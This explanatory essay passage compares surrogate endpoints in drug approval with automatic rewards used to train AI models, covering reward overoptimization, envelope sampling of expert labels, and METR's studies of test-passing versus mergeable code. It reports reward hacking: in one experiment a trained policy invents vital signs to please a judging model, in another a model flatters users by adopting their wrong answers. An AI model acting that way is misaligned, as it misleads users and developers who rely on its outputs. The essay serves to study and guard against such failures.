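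It's less clear that confirmation is getting faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. If the first analysis grouped drugs by the date of their accelerated approval, part of the fall is automatic, because a drug given accelerated approval in 2022 could be counted only if it received full approval within two years.

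The FDA can also decide what to do when a trial fails. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, received accelerated approval in 2023. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time it took to stand up, looked better, and families said these mattered to them. The FDA granted full approval, and extended accelerated approval to patients who could no longer walk. Several patients later died of liver failure. The agency demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug, then let shipments resume for patients who could still walk.

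Families' views are a good reason to choose different outcomes for the next trial, but a weaker reason to approve a drug that missed the outcome its investigators chose, because with enough secondary measures some will look good by chance.

The new rules are hardest to apply to drugs for very rare diseases. Fewer than 150 living Americans have Barth syndrome, which weakens the heart and slows growth. The first drug for it, Forzinity, did no better than placebo in the randomised part of its trial. The FDA turned down two applications, then suggested using the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee as a surrogate. It approved the drug on that basis in September 2025. The company couldn't easily run the confirmatory trial before approval because it planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive with the approval. The FDA gave the company until early 2026 to begin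 enrolling patients.

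## Testing a training reward as a surrogate

A developer can test a training reward with the method statisticians use for surrogate endpoints. Each comparison between two training runs takes the place of a clinical trial. The difference in the automatic score is the effect on the surrogate (S), and the difference in blind ratings by expert readers is the effect on the true endpoint (T). With enough comparisons, the developer can fit a line and see whether the changes that raise S most also raise T most.

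### The test on eight runs

Yin and colleagues' experiment allows a rough version of the test, though they didn't design it for this purpose. They trained eight copies of one small model on different prompts and rewards, which gives eight trials with the untrained model as a shared control. S is accuracy on MATH500, which uses the same kind of check as the verifiable reward on problems outside the training set, and T is the AlpacaEval win rate.

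| Prompts | Reward | Gain on MATH500 | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier and reward model | 9.4 | 42.2 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 8.2 | 25.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 7.6 | 56.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 7.2 | 30.0 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 7.0 | 49.7 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 7.0 | 43.5 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 6.0 | 30.8 |
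| Half many subjects, half chat | Verifier and reward model | 6.0 | 39.3 |

Both scores rose in every run, but across the eight runs the correlation between the two gains is only 0.08 (R² about 0.006). A developer who compared the model before and after any single run would have missed this and concluded that mathematics and conversation improve together. The runs form 28 pairs, two of which tie on MATH500. In 13 of the other 26, the run that was better at mathematics was also better at conversation.

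The fitted line is

predicted AlpacaEval gain = 34.3 + 0.75 × MATH500 gain

Nearly all of the prediction comes from the constant. For a new run with a typical MATH500 gain, the 95% prediction interval is roughly 10 to 70 points. The developer could be fairly sure that such a run would beat the untrained model, but the MATH500 score would not help them choose between runs. Choosing the run with the best MATH500 score would have given up 14.7 points on AlpacaEval.

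Including the untrained model as a ninth point raises the correlation sharply, to 0.75, because that model scores far below the others on both measures. This increase is misleading because it only reflects the difference already shown by the before-and-after comparison.

A surrogate can also pass the test. With Arena-Hard as S, the correlation with AlpacaEval is 0.96, and the two benchmarks order 27 of the 28 pairs the same way. But the same model judged both benchmarks, so any bias in its judgments raises both scores together, as shared patients did in the simulated screening trials. So these figures can't establish that Arena-Hard predicts what human readers would think.

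With only eight runs, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.08 is about −0.66 to 0.74, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Adding the four two-stage runs, which had twice as much training, raises the correlation only to 0.21. Four runs on the 8-billion-parameter model also give 0.21.

The MATH500 scores also cover a narrow range. The best and worst runs differ by 3.4 points, or 17 problems out of 500, and two runs of the same configuration differed by 2 points. Much of the variation in S is therefore chance, which pulls the correlation toward zero. The data show that MATH500 couldn't rank these training methods, but not that mathematical ability is unrelated to conversational ability.

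Finally, a judging model stands in for T. The second judge, which rescored three of the runs, gave AlpacaEval scores only about a third as high but ranked the runs in the same order. A judging model's ranking may be more trustworthy than its scores, but three runs are weak evidence for that too.

### Why a validated reward stops being valid

Training on a reward makes the policy more likely to produce whatever scores well, including responses that the reward overrates. These responses may have been so rare at the start that nobody saw one while checking the reward. A reward can therefore pass careful validation on ordinary responses and fail a few hundred training steps later.

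Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the best-known demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models to predict these labels, optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, and tracked the policy's gold score as training went on. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

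For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and returns to zero at d = 12.2.

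They also tested a simpler method, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the best one. They chose a formula for this method using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the results when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This suggests that the decline is predictable, at least in this setting.

Ordinary noise in the reward model doesn't explain the fall. If the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then a response that scores 2 points above average is on average better by

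2 × variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, that is 1 point. Noise makes the gain smaller than it looks, but choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain a fall in quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to the policy producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where length helps.

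A larger reward model or more labelled pairs reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help in this setting, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The larger of the two policies tested didn't reach its peak gold score any sooner.

The formula gives an argument for validating a reward repeatedly. If the developer splits the run into k equal stages and retrains the reward model on fresh labels between them, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. In the invented example, a policy that travels to d = 12.2 ends with no gain if it uses one reward model throughout, but with a gain of 6.8 if the run has four stages. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

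Their experiment also leaves out part of the problem, because the gold model is itself a model of human preferences. People can prefer a response that only appears to do what they wanted, and the gold score would not reflect this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of T. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit law for the number of labelled pairs, so developers can't use their results to determine how many labels would make a given amount of training safe.

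### What AI developers can do that drug developers can't

In other ways, testing is much easier in AI than in medicine. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs on the smaller model took about 20 to 27 GPU-hours. Sixty such runs would take roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, about as many as another team used on a single model of the same size, and would outnumber the cancer screening trials available for this kind of test. This advantage shrinks for the largest models, and a reward that works in small runs may fail in a large one.

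A developer can also give the same prompt to the policies from before and after a change, which has no equivalent for patients. The developer can then compare the responses to look for the kinds of prompt on which S rose and T fell, instead of inferring them from averages. If the new policy is worse, the developer can go back to the old one before anyone uses the new one.

T can also be measured on a sample of responses, because experts can read them soon after the policy writes them. The method of Ji and colleagues, described earlier, uses such a sample to correct an automatic score. They expect their recalibration step to help most in situations that are common with judging models, such as when the judge was trained on different kinds of text or gives only yes-or-no scores. But an accurate average is not enough for training, because a judge can be right on average over the current responses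 and still badly overrate a few, which the policy will then learn to produce.

### Choosing which responses experts should label

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which responses a developer should pay experts to label before training starts. They assume that the developer uses the labels to correct a judging model and then trains the policy on the corrected score. They also treat training as exact, so that the trained policy produces each response with probability proportional to

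original probability × e^(pressure × score)

where the pressure is higher when the developer lets the policy move further.

Suppose 99% of a model's responses are fine, and the judge and the experts agree about them. The other 1% have a defect, such as an invented fact. Experts would score these 1 point lower than a good response, but the judge scores them 1 point higher. A developer who checked eight responses at random would have a 92% chance of seeing no defect. With a pressure of 6, training multiplies the odds of a defective response by e⁶, or about 400, which raises the share of defective responses from 1% to 80%.

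The main theorem limits how much a developer can lose by training on the corrected score instead of on the experts' own:

loss ≤ ½ × pressure × coverage factor × remaining error

The remaining error is the variance of the difference between the experts' score and the corrected one, taken over the kind of responses the experts labelled. It is a variance because adding the same error to every response doesn't change which responses score higher. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how common a response could become after training to how common it was among the labelled ones. In the example, it is about 80 if the experts label ordinary responses, because a defect in 1% of the labelled responses could end up in 80% of the output. If half of the labelled responses had the defect, the factor would be about 2.

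Because the developer doesn't know in advance where the defects are, Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which favours any response that could become common under some plausible correction of the judge. In practice, the developer first trains a trial policy on the uncorrected judge, draws responses from it, and keeps the less probable ones more often than the more probable ones. They prove that this gives the smallest worst-case coverage factor, provided that the experts' scores and the corrected scores are both close enough to the original judge's, which they admit developers typically can't verify.

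In a test of the method on clinical notes, Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and a larger Qwen model scored how complete the notes were, including whether they recorded vital signs such as pulse and temperature. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the patient's vital signs look completely normal. The larger model gave full marks to Qwen3-4B's note, which included a blood pressure of 120/80, a pulse of 72 and three other invented measurements.

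Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled eight notes in place of physicians, and a third model used the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The researchers did this once with ordinary notes and once with notes from envelope sampling, then trained a policy on each new rubric. They repeated the whole process three times.

| | Updates | Quality (0–1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Completeness, original judge (0–1) |
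|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Labels on ordinary notes | 32 | 0.663 | 0.5% | 0.839 |
| Labels on ordinary notes | 64 | 0.589 | 15.1% | 0.860 |
| Labels on ordinary notes | 128 | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Labels from envelope sampling | 32 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.831 |
| Labels from envelope sampling | 64 | 0.666 | 2.1% | 0.846 |
| Labels from envelope sampling | 128 | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

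After 32 updates, the two rubrics looked equally safe. By 64 updates, training on one of them was leading the policy to invent measurements, while the original judge's completeness score kept rising. A developer who stopped checking at 32 updates would have missed this divergence.

The results are less decisive than they look in the table. Envelope sampling prevented harm, but quality ended where it had started (0.658 against 0.651), so training on the better rubric brought no clear benefit. The ordinary notes didn't completely hide the problem, since in the one pair of rubrics printed in full, the rubric based on those notes does warn against inventing vital signs. The difference seems to be the penalty, as the rubrics from envelope sampling gave the lowest mark for any invented number and the others only reduced the mark.

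Chance also played a large part. In the first repetition, after 64 updates, 13 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs with the ordinary rubric, and none did with the envelope rubric. When the researchers reran the training twice with the same two rubrics, the totals were 15 of 128 with the ordinary rubric and 10 of 128 with the envelope rubric, a much smaller gap in the same direction.

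In the other experiment, which concerned flattery, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model initially got 3.1% of the questions wrong, and optimising it against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from envelope sampling instead brought it down to 2.1%.

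This experiment was a calculation, since the researchers allowed only two possible answers to each question and worked out the effect of training exactly. It also makes ordinary sampling look worse than it need be, because anyone could have labelled each of the 116 distinct answers once. Ordinary sampling needed more than 14,000 draws to find them all because it kept returning the same correct answers, whereas envelope sampling needed about 450. Envelope sampling's advantage could matter with real prompts, where nobody can list every possible response.

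Developers may not need the full method. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that labelling responses taken directly from the trial policy also worked in both experiments. Developers could therefore let a policy exploit the judge first and then have experts read its responses. Envelope sampling improves on this when the judge overrates several kinds of rare response by different amounts, or underrates the typical ones.

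### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers accept

Software is a rare case where we can compare a verifiable score with expert judgement on the same work. A program can check whether new code passes a set of tests, and a project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project. Passing the tests is S and merging is T.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made a small first comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four that had passed. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to some other qualities of the code. For example,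 formatting problems affected 75% of the submissions that passed and 73% of those that failed. This is only weak evidence, because just four of the reviewed submissions had passed.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a stronger test, because real maintainers reviewed the code without knowing who had written it. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. T is therefore noisy even when experts supply it. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

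After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to code that didn't solve the problem. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score. METR doesn't take this gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review.

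Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that this can happen when tests are written for one particular change. It seems to have been rare here. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one on only one of 27 issues.

S could still be a good surrogate despite the 24-point gap. If every model lost the same 24 points, the tests would still rank them perfectly. It matters more whether gains on the tests from one model to the next come with similar gains in maintainer acceptance or code quality, and they don't always. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more. Between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number rose only from 60 to 63, while code quality improved noticeably.

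METR also estimated that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the estimate includes only the leading model at each date. The models also differ in far more than their rewards, so none of this shows that training on tests caused the gap.

One response is to build a better surrogate. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. The benchmark combines hidden tests with a rubric, written by maintainers, that covers style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). A maintainer's rubric is probably closer to T than tests alone, but it is still a checklist, and a developer who trained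 on it would face the problems that medical rubrics had.

Another response is to add a second score. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly borrow from medicine the question of whether an easily obtained measurement can replace the outcome. They had AI agents write tests to expose a known bug. A developer can see at once whether such a test fails on the faulty code, as it should. The outcome is whether the test also passes once someone fixes the bug and still fails after an unrelated change, which neither the agents nor the judges could see. Of 722 tests that failed on the faulty code, only 28.8% met the full standard.

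They then tested whether a judging model that read the agent's work step by step could predict the hidden outcome better than the visible result and the cost of the work did. Four smaller judges added nothing measurable. A judge with 32 billion parameters added 0.05 to the AUC, which is the chance of ranking a good test above a bad one. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, could provide most of that improvement. So a second surrogate isn't always worth having, and the developer needs the true outcome for some cases to find out whether it is.

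### Checks before and during training

If a developer uses the experts' ratings to rewrite the rubric or to pick the best version of the policy, those ratings become part of the optimisation and no longer test it. Dandapanthula and colleagues kept separate sets of appointments for the two purposes, and developers could do the same. The experts shouldn't know which policy wrote a response or what the automatic score was. Yan and colleagues found that giving a judge the visible result raised its apparent accuracy by 0.10, because the judge could repeat that result. Mixing in some responses of known quality, as METR did with the human patches, also helps measure how much the experts disagree with past decisions.

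The experts also need a way to report problems that nobody listed. The completeness rubric had no item for invented vital signs, and the researchers could track them only because the reference model counted them separately.

The number of runs matters as much as the number of ratings. If the correlation between the effects on S and T were 0.8, eight runs would give a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.96, and thirty runs would narrow it to 0.62 to 0.90. The runs should differ in the choices the developer wants to make, such as the mix of prompts or the weight on each reward. Some should be exact repeats, to show how much the scores vary by chance. With about 400 blind comparisons per run, a win rate is accurate to within 5 percentage points, so thirty runs would need about 12,000 comparisons. That is a lot of reading, but a developer can spread it over many projects that use the same reward.

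A successful test applies only to the starting model, prompts, judge and length of training it used. If one of these changes, the result may not carry over, just as evidence from old drugs may not apply to a new one. Repeating the full set of thirty runs after every change would be impractical, but experts can read a sample of the new policy's responses. The sample should be weighted toward the responses the judge scored highest, since any exploit should show up there first.

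The developer has to repeat the same check during a run, because the policy keeps changing. The clinical notes went from harmless to seriously inaccurate between the 32nd and 64th updates. The developer should decide beforehand how far the experts' ratings can fall before the run is stopped, because the automatic score may give no reason to stop.
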